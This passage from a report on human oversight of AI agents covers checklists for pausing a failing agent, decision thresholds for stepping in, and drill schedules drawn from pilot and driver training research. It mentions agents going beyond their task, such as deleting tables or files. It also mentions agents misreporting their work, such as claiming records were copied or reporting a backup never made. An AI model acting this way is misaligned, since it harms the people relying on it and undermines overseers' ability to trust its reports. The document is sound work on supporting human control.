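A loss of 13 milliseconds makes no difference to someone who needs a minute to understand a log. Participants also didn't have to remember a complicated situation during the interruption, as an overseer would, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people resume a half-finished investigation. It does give some support for alerts that indicate what kind of action is needed, since these helped even when people were interrupted.

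### A proposed check for AI agents

The following proposed check applies the same idea to someone who has to step in while an AI agent is working. The experiments on drivers suggest its general form, but they did not test it, and none involved AI agents.

| Step | What to find out | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold the agent | Has it really stopped? | The number of old tables stays at nine |
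| 2. Read the goal | What was the agent supposed to achieve, in the original words? | Move the customer records to the new database that the shop will use |
| 3. Read the last actions | What did it finish, and what was it in the middle of? | It finished deleting the eleventh table and had not started on the next |
| 4. See what has changed | What is different now, according to the systems themselves? | Eleven tables are gone, and the copies are on the test server |
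| 5. Find what cannot be undone | What is already lost, and what will be lost if nobody acts? | Nothing yet, if the copies are complete, but tonight's wipe will destroy them |

In CHAT, the driver takes control last because the car can keep driving safely while the driver looks around. With a failing agent, the overseer starts with the hold, unless stopping the agent midway would itself do harm, and makes sure the hold has worked.

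Even the person who wrote the goal may need to reread it. Someone with seven agents running may not remember exactly what they asked this one to do, and they can't judge whether an action was wrong without knowing what it was for. The original wording may also be the cause of the failure. If the engineer in the shop wrote "the new database" without naming the server, a fresh agent with the same instructions could make the same mistake.

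In the fifth step, the overseer checks for upcoming damage as well as past damage. An overseer who asks only what the agent has already destroyed could miss the nightly wipe, which will run even if the agent has stopped.

Pilots and drivers have to remember their procedures, so a catchy name helps. An overseer at a desk can keep these five lines next to the screen. The overseer would still need to rehearse, because they might know to look for changes but not know which command lists them.

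A rehearsal could start from a copy of a real run, paused partway through. The overseer would have a few minutes to write down an answer to each question, then compare the answers with what had happened.

To test the check fairly, researchers should have another group spend the same time on the same paused runs without the check, then measure how much of the work each group saves. Otherwise the result could be like CHAT's, in which people clearly looked around more but it was unclear whether they were safer.

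### Handover notes

An agent could make the check faster by keeping a short handover note as it works, listing the goal, the last finished action, anything half done and any irreversible step. If the overseer decided to restart the job with a fresh agent, that agent could also use the note, as it would otherwise have no record of the first one's work.

The note may contain the same mistake as the work. In the shop, the agent would probably have written that it had copied all the records to the new database and that the counts matched. An engineer in a hurry could read this, feel reassured and let the deletions continue. It would be safer for ordinary software to fill in facts such as the commands, times and server name directly from the log. The agent's explanation could appear below them, labelled as the agent's account.

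Overseers could also keep their own notes by writing down their answers to the checklist questions. If a phone call interrupts them after the third question, they can see where to continue, and a colleague has something to work from. The agent must stay paused during the call, or the answers may be out of date by the time the call ends.

None of the driving experiments tested written notes, so we don't know how much they would help people take over from agents. A trial could give some overseers a note and others only the log, and compare how quickly and accurately they answer the five questions. Some of the notes should be wrong, to test whether people still check the systems after reading that everything is fine.

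## Deciding whether to pause, correct or take over

Before checking the situation, the overseer has only a suspicion and must judge whether it justifies pausing the agent. Once they have checked and know the state of the work, they must choose between letting the agent continue, correcting it and doing the work themselves.

### What the options cost

| Option | What it costs | In the shop's case |
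|---|---|---|
| Pause | A short delay, and perhaps a half-finished step | The deletions stop at eleven tables |
| Correct | Writing the correction and waiting while the agent redoes the work | Tell the agent which server is live and have it copy the records again |
| Undo | Any good work done since the fault; impossible for payments and sent emails | Restore the eleven tables from the copies |
| Finish by hand | The overseer's own time, and the skill to do the job | The engineer copies the records personally |
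| Hand back | Explaining what has changed, then watching again | The agent resumes once the records are safe |

Most people seem to try a correction first. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use commercial agents for five tasks each, such as planning a trip or copying invoices into a spreadsheet. In 33 of the 40 trials, the person corrected a mistake, usually by telling the agent how to fix it and waiting while it redid the later steps. In two trials with documents, people downloaded the file and fixed the error themselves because it was minor.

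When people correct an agent, they spend most of the time waiting for it. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents that made mistakes. The average task took 247 seconds. The agent's work, including the steps it redid, took 78 percent of that time. Checking the results took 13 percent, and finding the error took 9 percent.

Scheduled checks partway through the task cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229. They reduced the time by about 29 percent when the error came early, because finding it late would have meant redoing nearly everything, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the error came late. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so the checks would save less time with an agent that is usually right.

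A correction can also fail. In the benchmark *ReplayRCA*, AI models looked for the decisive mistake in each of 62 failed agent runs and replaced a single action, after which the agent carried on alone. The best model raised the success rate by 51 percentage points compared with replaying the agent's original action. So one well-placed correction often rescues a run, but not reliably enough for the overseer to stop watching.

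Handing control back to an agent is riskier if nobody tells it what went wrong. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that when AI agents continued a run that contained an earlier, hidden error, they noticed at most 44 percent of such errors and completed at most 25.5 percent of the tasks, even with three attempts.

### The threshold for stepping in

Stopping an agent is worthwhile when the expected loss from letting it run exceeds the expected cost of stopping it. Let p be the probability that the run is failing, L the loss if a failing run continues, and S the cost of stopping a sound run. Letting the agent continue costs p × L on average, and stopping it costs (1 − p) × S. The overseer should therefore stop the agent when:

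p × L > (1 − p) × S

Adding p × S to both sides gives p × (S + L) > S, and therefore:

p > S / (S + L)

Suppose a needless stop wastes 10 minutes and a missed fault wastes 600. Stopping then wastes less time on average when the probability of a fault is above 10 / 610, or about 1.6 percent. At a probability of 1 percent, continuing wastes an average of 6 minutes and stopping wastes 9.9. At 2 percent, continuing wastes 12 minutes and stopping wastes 9.8.

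Few people can tell whether they think a fault is 1 percent or 2 percent likely. It is easier to ask how many needless stops would be as bad as one missed fault. Here the answer is 600 / 10 = 60.

Even a weak clue can justify stopping the agent. Suppose one run in 100 fails, so p starts at 1 percent, and the overseer then sees an unusual line in the log that is twice as common in failing runs as in sound ones. The odds of failure double from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99. That raises p to about 2 percent, which is high enough that the overseer should stop the agent.

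L includes only the loss that stopping can still prevent, so it excluded the PocketOS database once the agent had sent the deletion command.

S can also be large. If halting a payment run midway means spending 200 minutes working out which payments went through, the threshold rises to 200 / 800, or 25 percent.

How quickly an overseer should suspect a fault also depends on the time lost to missed faults and needless stops. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, an overseer who demanded less evidence caught two more faults but stopped 43 more sound runs. Catching those two faults saves 1,200 minutes. If each needless stop takes 10 minutes, the extra stops waste only 430 minutes. If each takes 60 minutes, they waste 2,580, and the overseer would do better to demand more evidence.

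### Why pausing deserves a lower threshold

A needless pause wastes less time than a needless takeover, so it takes less evidence to justify one. The following costs are invented, apart from the missed fault, which still costs 600 minutes:

| What the overseer does to a sound run | Minutes wasted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses it, reads the log and lets it resume | 2 | 0.3% |
| Stops it and restarts it with new instructions | 10 | 1.6% |
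| Takes over and finishes the job by hand | 60 | 9.1% |

A pause also gives the overseer a chance to learn more before choosing a more disruptive response. Doctors face a similar choice when they can order a test before deciding on treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes the approach of Pauker and Kassirer, who introduced thresholds to medicine. The doctor does nothing if the disease is so unlikely that even a positive test would not justify treatment, treats at once if it is so likely that even a negative test would not rule it out, and orders the test if the probability is in between.

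For an overseer, reading the log is the test. Suppose that a two-minute look reveals 80 percent of failing runs but also makes 5 percent of sound runs seem to be failing, and that the overseer finishes by hand any run that seems to be failing. The average costs in minutes are then:

- Let the agent run: 600p
- Take over at once: 60(1 − p)
- Pause and look first: 2 + 0.2 × 600p + 0.05 × 60(1 − p), which comes to 5 + 117p

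Pausing to look is the best choice when p is between about 1 and 31 percent. If looking always gave the right answer, the range would be 0.3 to 97 percent. Someone who learns to read logs well can therefore pause in more situations, and will less often need to take over on suspicion alone.

### People may wait for too much evidence

Clinicians seem to demand far more certainty before treating tuberculosis than they would need under the formula. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, the calculated treatment threshold was about a 2 to 3 percent probability of tuberculosis, but most physicians said they would not treat a patient below 20 to 50 percent.

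One possible reason is that clinicians feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by waiting. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 percent, but their intuitive threshold was still much higher, at 52.5 percent. In a larger study in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, including cost and regret did not raise the calculated threshold, so regret is at best part of the explanation.

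Overseers may be less reluctant to pause an agent, since a pause does not expose anyone to a dangerous drug. Researchers could test this by asking overseers how likely a failure would have to be before they stopped an agent, then comparing the answers with the harm that stopping and failure would each cause.

Telling people the threshold may not be enough. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave written cases to 41 people, nearly all of them practising physicians, and told them at the start the probability above which treatment was justified. Fewer chose to treat when the harms were larger relative to the benefits, as the formula predicts. But a model that also included intuition and regret matched their choices better, though it had the advantage of using each person's own ratings of regret. Still, the result suggests that overseers need to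 practise the decision as well as learn the rule.

### How people step in now

The Carnegie Mellon study *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, which introduced the handback rate, identified four styles of stepping in. Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each completed 20 web tasks with an agent, half of them set by the researchers and half of their own choosing. The researchers grouped the participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did themselves, how late they did it and whether they gave control back:

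- **Takeover:** They stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves.
- **Hands-on:** They stepped in often, did a lot themselves and gave control back some of the time.
- **Hands-off:** They let the agent work and did not step in.
- **Collaborative:** They stepped in earlier, for specific reasons, and consistently gave control back.

The researchers set their clustering method to find four groups, so a different number might fit the data just as well. The groups are also small, with an average of only five of the 20 participants in each.

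On average, people took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a set task and were in control for 24 of the 117 seconds. The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, almost three times what its averages imply. People stepped in when the agent got stuck in a loop, ignored a price limit or couldn't handle a drop-down menu. Others realised only while watching that they hadn't told the agent which brand of toothpaste they wanted. Some took control before anything had gone wrong, especially to avoid a mistake they couldn't undo.

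The study does not show which style produces the best results. Under the threshold formula, the right choice depends on the consequences of stepping in or not and on how reliable the agent is, so a good overseer would change styles as these vary. Someone who never steps in loses little when the agent is looking up the popularity of a baby name, but might lose a lot when it is booking flights. The study's agent also ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and people may need to correct current agents less often.

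Larger datasets come from programming. Anthropic reports that experienced users of Claude Code skip approval more often and also interrupt more often, which it attributes to a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. It acknowledges that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions were justified.

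Outside researchers found a similar overall rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 4.5 percent of turns. They objected about ten times as often after it had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, far less often than Anthropic had reported, so overseers can't count on the agent to tell them when it needs help. The main results don't separate beginners from experienced users, so they don't confirm Anthropic's finding about experience.

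Baumann and colleagues also examined the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings. In many of them, the user had interrupted and ended the session before the agent produced anything useful. Some of these users may have stopped a sound run and others may have prevented serious damage, but it is impossible to tell from the logs because the agent never finished.

### Practising the decision

*ReplayRCA* solves this problem by replaying runs. A supervisor watches a recorded run and may replace one action just before the agent does something irreversible. The software restores the exact state at that point and lets the agent continue five times from the new action and five times from its original one. The score is the difference between the two success rates, minus 5 points for interrupting.

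An intervention that breaks a sound run therefore loses points. In the part of the benchmark where AI models diagnose failed runs afterwards, one model changed the amount of a refund. The agent had succeeded in three of five continuations with its original action, but it failed all five after the change, so the change scored minus 60 points. All the supervisors were AI models, so their scores don't indicate how well people would do, but the same method could be used to score people.

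In a drill, the trainee would see the goal of a saved run and its log up to some point. The instructions would include the consequences of a needless stop and of a missed fault. The trainee would then have a short time to decide whether to let the agent continue, pause it, correct it, undo its work or finish the task by hand. Afterwards, the software would replay the run with and without that choice and show the trainee both results.

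The drill needs sound runs as well as failing ones, and some of the sound runs should look odd. Otherwise trainees could score well by stopping everything unusual. The proportion of failing runs also has to suit the costs. Suppose that a drill contains 18 sound runs and 2 failing ones, and that a needless stop costs 10 minutes:

| What the trainee does | Minutes lost if a missed fault costs 600 | Minutes lost if a missed fault costs 60 |
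|---|---|---|
| Never stops a run | 1,200 | 120 |
| Stops every run | 180 | 180 |
| Catches one fault and stops one sound run | 610 | 70 |
| Catches both faults and stops four sound runs | 40 | 40 |

If a missed fault counts as 600 minutes lost, a trainee who stops every run without reading anything loses less time than one who catches half the faults and makes only one needless stop, because a tenth of the runs are failing, far above the 1.6 percent threshold for stopping. If a missed fault counts as 60 minutes, the threshold rises to 14 percent and stopping every run becomes the worst strategy in the table. The share of failing runs was even higher in the live test in *ReplayRCA*, where 62 of the 87 runs were heading for failure. People who practised on such a mix might come to expect failure far too often.

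Reducing the consequences of a missed fault has a drawback too, because trainees could become too slow to stop agents whose mistakes do serious harm. The drill should therefore present the same log with different consequences. An unexplained deletion may not justify a pause if it happens in a test copy that the company can rebuild in a minute, but the overseer should pause the agent immediately if it happens in the live database.

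## Unpredictable and varied practice

Trainees who replay the same saved runs will soon remember which ones fail and when. They can then make the right decision without working out what is wrong, which does little to prepare them for a new failure. Airlines have long had this problem.

Pilots' emergency drills are predictable for practical reasons. Many airlines have only a few simulator scenarios, and pilots tell each other what to expect, according to TU Delft's *Unpredictable training better prepares pilots for emergencies* (2019). Tests also have to be the same for everyone. Airlines have little time for training, and van Oorschot (2017), in *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, argues that they often spend it on the specific skills regulators require them to test.

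Pilots know what is coming in these drills, so they don't practise recognising the problem. Investigators criticised exercises for the same flaw after the Air France 447 accident. The test doesn't reveal this gap because pilots know what is coming there too.

More drills of the same kind won't close the gap. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that a modern aircraft can get into too many states for anyone to prepare an "if this, then that" response to each.

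### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested how well pilots handle emergencies that look different from the drill. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them emergencies from their regular training. All 18 responded correctly, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the study. The researchers then presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots had not met in training, and the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

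The emergencies were a stall, an engine failure on take-off and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) close to the ground. Diarra and colleagues also report that the pilots took longer to respond when an event surprised them.

The same pilots did well and then badly, so a lack of basic skill can't explain the result. But some of the unfamiliar versions may have been harder. Landman's stall experiment is more informative on this point because the stall was the same both times, and the pilots still followed the procedure less well when they did not expect it.

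Casner advises airlines to vary their drills and sometimes surprise pilots. The experiment did not evaluate this advice, because it compared two kinds of test rather than two kinds of training.

### The same failures, practised in two ways

In an experiment published in 2018, Landman had 20 airline pilots practise a set of failures in a simulator. The failures were predictable for half of the pilots and unpredictable for the other half. The pilots flew a simulated Piper Seneca, a light aircraft with a propeller engine on each wing, which was largely unfamiliar to them.

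When one engine of such an aircraft fails, the other pushes the nose to one side and makes the aircraft roll. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and the ailerons (the movable surfaces on the wings that control roll), but both work less well as the aircraft slows down. Below about 80 knots, they can no longer counter the full power of one engine, so adding power can make the pilot lose control. The pilot can also steer by giving the two engines different amounts of power, which helps when the rudder fails.

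Every pilot practised 14 short runs, which took about 30 minutes of flying in both groups:

| | Predictable practice | Unpredictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Six engine failures on take-off, then four rudder failures, then four engine failures on approach | Two runs of each kind in turn, then two of each again, then two more take-offs |
| Variation | One version of each failure, repeated, with a second version for half of the take-offs | A different version every time |
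| What pilots heard beforehand | What would fail, when, and how to respond | Only that something would fail |
| What they heard after the first run of a pair | Nothing new | What had failed and how to respond |

The versions differed in when the failure came, which side it affected and the wind conditions. Some also added turbulence or poor visibility. Both groups received the same instructions on how to respond, but the unpredictable group had to try to work out the problem first.

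Van Oorschot's thesis, which Landman co-supervised, reports 21 pilots instead of 20, but it describes the same experiment, with the same simulator, aircraft and order of runs, so it does not independently confirm the result.

### Nine landings against two

After practising, all the pilots flew two surprise tests. The first was unrelated to the failures they had practised. After take-off, the airspeed indicator began to read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second. The group with unpredictable practice took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem and the group with predictable practice took 136, but the difference was not statistically significant.

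The second test combined failures from the practice runs in a new way. The right engine lost power gradually during take-off instead of all at once, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots then had to land, which they had not practised with these failures. They could do so by keeping their speed up, or by using little power and descending more steeply.

| Second surprise test | Predictable practice | Unpredictable practice |
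|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Lost control | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine on slowing to 80 knots | 56% | 19% |
| Pilots' rating of how easy the events were to understand, from 1 to 5 | 3.10 | 3.95 |

The throttle settings help explain the landings. When three pilots in the predictable group lost control of the roll, they added power, which made the problem worse. Pilots in the unpredictable group generally used much less power at the speed where power was most dangerous.

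The two groups were equally good at precise manual flying before and after the practice, so the unpredictable group's advantage seems to come from knowing what to do with the controls, not from handling them more skilfully.

Such a large difference in landings is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 56 to almost 100 percent, and 2 out of 10 with a rate from about 3 to 56 percent.

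### Learning the principle

Landman's explanation is that pilots build better mental models when unpredictable practice makes them work out what is happening. In terms of the model of surprise described earlier, they build a frame that also fits situations they have not practised.

A pilot who always practices the same engine failure can learn a fixed sequence, such as "when the landing gear comes up, press the right pedal", which is wrong when the other engine fails. If practice keeps varying which engine fails, when it fails and the wind, only general rules still work, such as "the slower I fly, the less power I can use on one engine".

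Van Oorschot gives a reason for each part of the method. Varying the details helps people learn which signs are reliable. Mixing the failures stops them from assuming that the next problem will have the same solution as the last. Explaining the failure only afterwards lets them try to find the answer themselves, which should make it more useful for later problems.

The results only partly support this explanation. Pilots who had practised unpredictably found the second test easier to understand and used the throttle better, but they were no faster at calling out the engine failure, taking 22.0 seconds on average compared with 20.5 for the others. If the practice had mainly taught them to recognise failures, they should have been faster. However, several pilots never called out the failure, perhaps because they were too busy flying, so these times are a rough measure of how quickly they recognised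 it.

Practising approaches with either engine failing may also have helped the unpredictable group. The predictable group had only practised approaches with a failed left engine, and in the test the right engine lost power. Varied practice makes it more likely that a real failure will resemble one the person has already met, even if they have learned no general principle.

Three pilots in the unpredictable group also lost control of the roll during practice, which probably taught them a memorable lesson about flying too slowly. The difference in landings remained statistically significant when these three were excluded.

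Because the two groups differed in variety, order and instructions, the experiment can't show which of these mattered. A later study, *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding*, by van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, provides some support for letting people find things out for themselves. Pilots who learned about the autopilot by exploring problems were faster than a control group at choosing the most suitable mode that still worked. The researchers conclude that this kind of training needs an appropriate amount of guidance.

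### Slower in practice

The unpredictable group looked worse during practice. They took longer to identify the rudder failures and the first engine failure on approach. An instructor who judged the two courses by these sessions would have chosen the predictable one, but eight of ten pilots failed to land on the runway after that course.

Van Oorschot found the same pattern in an earlier study by Huet and others. People who practised under varying conditions scored lower during four days of training, but their performance dropped less when they moved to a new situation.

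The pattern appeared again in Landman, Pennings and colleagues (2022), in *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability*, this time with volunteers playing a computer game at home. The players flew a spaceship and had to disarm mines by pressing keys in the right order. There were three kinds of mine, each with its own procedure, and three ways of practising:

- The low-variety group practised one kind of mine per session.
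- The medium-variety group began with one kind at a time and gradually mixed them.
- The high-variety group practised all three kinds in every session.

By the last practice session, the low-variety group typically disarmed a mine in 4 seconds, about 2 seconds faster than the other groups. Much of this lead came from knowing which mine would appear. When the researchers mixed the mines in a test right afterwards, the low-variety group made more mistakes on the first step than both other groups and was slower than the high-variety group.

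Instructors therefore need to test people on something new before deciding which course works better. For an overseer of AI agents, the test should be a failing run they haven't seen, with no hint that it is failing.

### Whether variety can go too far

In another test in the game, players met a new kind of mine that needed only the first and last steps of a procedure they already knew. The high-variety group made more errors than the low-variety group, although the groups were about equally fast. Landman and colleagues conclude that both too much and too little variety can do harm.

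This evidence is weak. The researchers made many comparisons, and the difference in errors only just reached statistical significance. They had expected the medium-variety group to do best on the mixed and new mines. It was never significantly worse than any other group in these tests, but it did not clearly do best. When the players came back a week later, all the differences had disappeared.

The pilots' advantage might also have disappeared with time. They took the test shortly after practising, so nobody knows whether the unpredictable group would still have landed more often a week later. But flying is very different from pressing keys in a game, and the players had less to understand, so the pilots' advantage might last longer.

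Starting with a few predictable runs still seems sensible. TU Delft's article describes them as a good basis, as long as the training does not stop there. Landman compares the training to boxing, where hitting a punchbag is useful but boxers also need to spar with opponents they can't predict.

### No replication so far

As of 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with another group of pilots. In her 2019 doctoral thesis, Landman called for trials in real pilot training, first in airline simulators and then by looking back at pilots' performance in service.

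The second step will be hard because, as Hancock and colleagues point out, serious accidents are already so rare that even a very good course could reduce them only slightly. Organisations that use AI agents may be able to measure the effect of training sooner if their agents fail more often than aircraft do.

In *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025) gave trainee pilots in China unexpected problems in a familiar single-engine aircraft and a less familiar twin-engine one. An urgent problem disrupted flying more in the less familiar aircraft. The researchers recommend training on several types of aircraft, but they did not test such training. The type of emergency could also explain the difference, because the urgent problem was a stall in one aircraft and an engine failure in the other.

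The most important limit for overseers is that the pilots' advantage appeared only where the principle they had practised applied. The practice did not reliably help them with the faulty airspeed indicator, though there were too few pilots to rule out a moderate benefit. The benefit was similarly limited in the experiments on planted faults.

A course that varies only the details of one kind of failure will probably leave overseers unprepared for other kinds. Hancock and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that nobody can train for what is truly unknown, because people who had trained for an event would be falling back on what they had learned rather than adapting. Varied practice can still help people recognise more kinds of failure, even if it can't cover them all.

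### What to keep the same

Some responses should stay predictable. Hancock and colleagues relay the advice that pilots should "overlearn" recovery actions, meaning that they keep practising after they can do them correctly, until the actions need little thought. Overlearning and varied practice suit different parts of the task. A pilot who has worked out that the aircraft is stalling should not have to think about how to lower the nose.

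Overseers should overlearn how to stop the agent. They should know the stop command by heart, use the same one every time if possible, and check that it has worked. Training should vary the faults that make stopping necessary. It should also include a few jobs that are dangerous to interrupt, such as a payment run, so that overseers don't learn to stop the agent by reflex in every situation.

### A drill schedule for overseers of AI agents

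The following schedule is an untested example of how to apply these ideas to AI agents. The runs would be recordings or would use copies of the data.

The schedule uses three types of fault:

- **Wrong target:** the agent does the right thing in the wrong place, such as copying records to a test database.
- **Ignored requirement:** the agent leaves out part of the instructions, such as subtracting refunds from a bill.
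- **More than was asked:** the agent goes beyond its task, such as deleting files that it was supposed to sort.

Each fault can come early, midway or near the end of a run. It can be visible (it causes an error message), faint (it leaves an odd line in the log) or silent (it shows only if the overseer checks the data or the system). That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, too many for a short course. Nine runs are enough to include every type at every time and at every level of visibility:

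| Type of fault | Early | Midway | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Visible | Faint | Silent |
| Ignored requirement | Faint | Silent | Visible |
| More than was asked | Silent | Visible | Faint |

Each level of visibility appears once in every row and column, so trainees can't learn to assume that late faults are always silent or that an agent working in the wrong place always triggers an error.

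The course begins with a short predictable part. The instructor shows one announced example of each type, and the trainee practises the stop command. After that come three sessions of eight unannounced runs:

| Run | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | Sound, but looks odd | More than was asked, early, silent |
| 2 | Wrong target, early, visible | Sound | Sound |
| 3 | Sound, but looks odd | Sound | Wrong target, near the end, silent |
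| 4 | Ignored requirement, midway, silent | Sound | Sound, but looks odd |
| 5 | More than was asked, near the end, faint | More than was asked, midway, visible | Sound |
| 6 | Sound | Sound, but looks odd | Sound |
| 7 | Wrong target, midway, faint | Ignored requirement, early, faint | Sound, but looks odd |
| 8 | Sound, but looks odd | Sound | Ignored requirement, near the end, visible |

The sessions contain four, two and three faults. If each contained three, a trainee who had found three could relax for the rest of the session. The instructor should also change the order for each new group, because trainees talk to each other, as pilots do.

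The agent's job needs to vary as well. In one run, the agent could mistakenly act on a test database. In another, it could email this month's invoices to last year's customers, and in a third it could tidy the wrong person's folder. A trainee who has seen only the database version may learn to look for the word "test" in a server name. Seeing all three makes them more likely to learn to check where the agent's actions are taking effect.

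After each run, trainees write down whether anything was wrong, what it was and which sign revealed it. The instructor then explains what happened. The unpredictable group of pilots experienced the same order. The written answers also show which trainees stopped a failing run for the wrong reason.

Nine of the 24 runs contain a fault, so the instructor needs to warn trainees that faults are much rarer in ordinary work. Planting occasional faults in real work, as airports do, would keep the rate closer to normal, but trainees would take much longer to encounter all nine.

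Scores during the three sessions will probably look disappointing, especially beside those of a group that practises one type of fault at a time. A fair comparison requires a later test with new runs. Some runs should contain the three practised types of fault in unfamiliar jobs, and at least one should contain a type that nobody has practised, such as an agent reporting a backup it never made. If trainees catch the practised faults but miss the false report, the next course should include false reports.

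## Learning where the agent fails and how sure to be

Varied drills show overseers several ways in which an agent can fail. But someone can know all of them and still check too little, or feel too sure after a poor check. Training can change three things, and not always together:

- knowledge of where the agent fails
- trust in the agent, or how willing the overseer is to rely on it
- confidence in one's own checking, or how sure the overseer is that a check would have exposed a fault

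The engineer in the shop could go wrong on any of them. They might not know that agents mix up databases. They might know it but trust this agent too much to check. Or they might check, see that the record counts match and feel certain that nothing is wrong, like the programmers who were highly confident in code with faults they had missed.

### Teaching the limits or the responsibility

Courses on driver assistance usually list the situations in which the system may fail. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) compared such a list with a lesson on the driver's responsibilities. The lessons covered adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead, and lane keeping assistance. Drivers have to supervise these systems constantly, so their role is closer to that of an agent's overseer than the role of a driver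 in a Level 3 car is.

Both lessons were videos of about eight minutes. The limitation video covered 20 situations in which the cruise control may not work and 21 in which the lane keeping may not. The responsibility video showed only two situations, each twice, first with the driver looking at a phone and crashing, then with the driver watching the road and avoiding the crash.

DeGuzman first tested the videos online with 62 people, who watched 16 dashcam clips and said what they would do in each. Compared with the short lesson, the long list of limits made people more inclined to take over in general, including when the system could handle the situation, but no better at telling when to take over. The greater inclination to take over had disappeared when DeGuzman retested them at least four weeks later.

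The list also put some people off. Of the 16 who had never used such systems and saw the limitation video, seven (44 percent) became less interested in using them, compared with 13 percent in the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the interviews, in which one participant complained that there were "just too many negative possibilities". Two others instead concluded that they could safely do something else whenever the situation was not on the list.

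DeGuzman then put 40 drivers in a simulator. Thirteen had seen one video, 13 had seen the other, and 14 had seen neither. The drivers had a search task on a side screen, and an alert appeared if they looked away from the road for three seconds. Each driver met eight events, such as a car cutting in, and had to act in four of them to avoid a collision.

Before any sign of trouble, the responsibility group made 75 percent fewer long glances at the side screen than the untrained group and 65 percent fewer than the limitation group. They also took over sooner than the limitation group (p < 0.001) and the untrained group, though the difference from the untrained group was only just significant (p = 0.04).

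The second comparison did not hold up when DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez published the experiment with 47 drivers as *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024). They report that the responsibility group and the untrained group both took over sooner than the limitation group. The responsibility lesson may therefore have kept people's eyes on the road without making them take over faster than no lesson, while the list of limits may have slowed takeovers.

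Taking over sooner did not measurably increase drivers' gap to the vehicle ahead. Trust and knowledge did not differ significantly between the groups, and trust did not differ in the experiment by Wang and colleagues either. The lesson therefore seems to have changed what people did but not what they knew or how much they trusted the car, although with 13 people per group the study could have missed a moderate difference. The responsibility video also used moving scenes while the other used still pictures, so it may have worked just by holding people's attention better.

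### When knowing the limits helps

Another simulator experiment found that drivers who knew the limits of adaptive cruise control did better. In *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020) used a four-question quiz on the system to recruit 39 people who scored well and 39 who scored badly. The first group then received a detailed explanation of how the system works and where it fails, while the second learned only how to operate it. In a test afterwards, the first group answered 92 percent of the questions about limits correctly and the second group 47 percent.

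During the drive, the cruise control failed to detect a slow motorcycle, roadworks and a car at the edge of the lane. Among drivers who switched it off, the better-informed ones did so sooner, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). They also kept further from the obstacle (p = 0.04). They had three collisions and the others had five, too few to compare.

Gaspar and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random, which weakens the result. Eighteen of the better-informed drivers had already driven a car with adaptive cruise control, compared with three of the others, so some of the advantage may come from experience. The better-informed drivers were also more likely to switch the system off when it was already slowing for a vehicle ahead. Knowing the system's limits may have made them more ready to step in generally, as the limitation video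 did for its viewers.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In the second, drivers had to recognise that the cruise control was ignoring a motorcycle, which is easier for someone who knows that this can happen. In DeGuzman's simulator, a tempting task drew people's eyes away from the road, and a list of 41 limits doesn't help drivers who aren't watching the road.

Overseers need to look and to know what to look for. A lesson on responsibility would not have told the programmers who missed silent faults which checks to run. It would make sense to teach people their responsibility first, then add a few limits they can experience for themselves. ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* describes a study in which drivers who experienced both routine events and rare failures of cruise control understood the system better than those who experienced only routine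 events. DeGuzman also cites a simulator study by Zheng and others in which people used cruise control more after learning both their role and the system's limits than after learning the limits alone.

### Learning an error boundary

In research on human-AI teams, a system's error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a computer game to study how people learn this boundary.

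Online workers had to decide whether objects on a screen were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The true answers were random, so workers couldn't learn the task itself, only when Marvin was wrong, for instance on every blue square. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could instead have the answer computed, which was always right but earned nothing.

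Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so someone who always accepted the advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Someone who knew the boundary exactly would accept only correct advice and earn 3.2 cents per object (0.8 × 4). People could profit only by learning where Marvin failed, because accepting a random share of the advice would also earn nothing on average.

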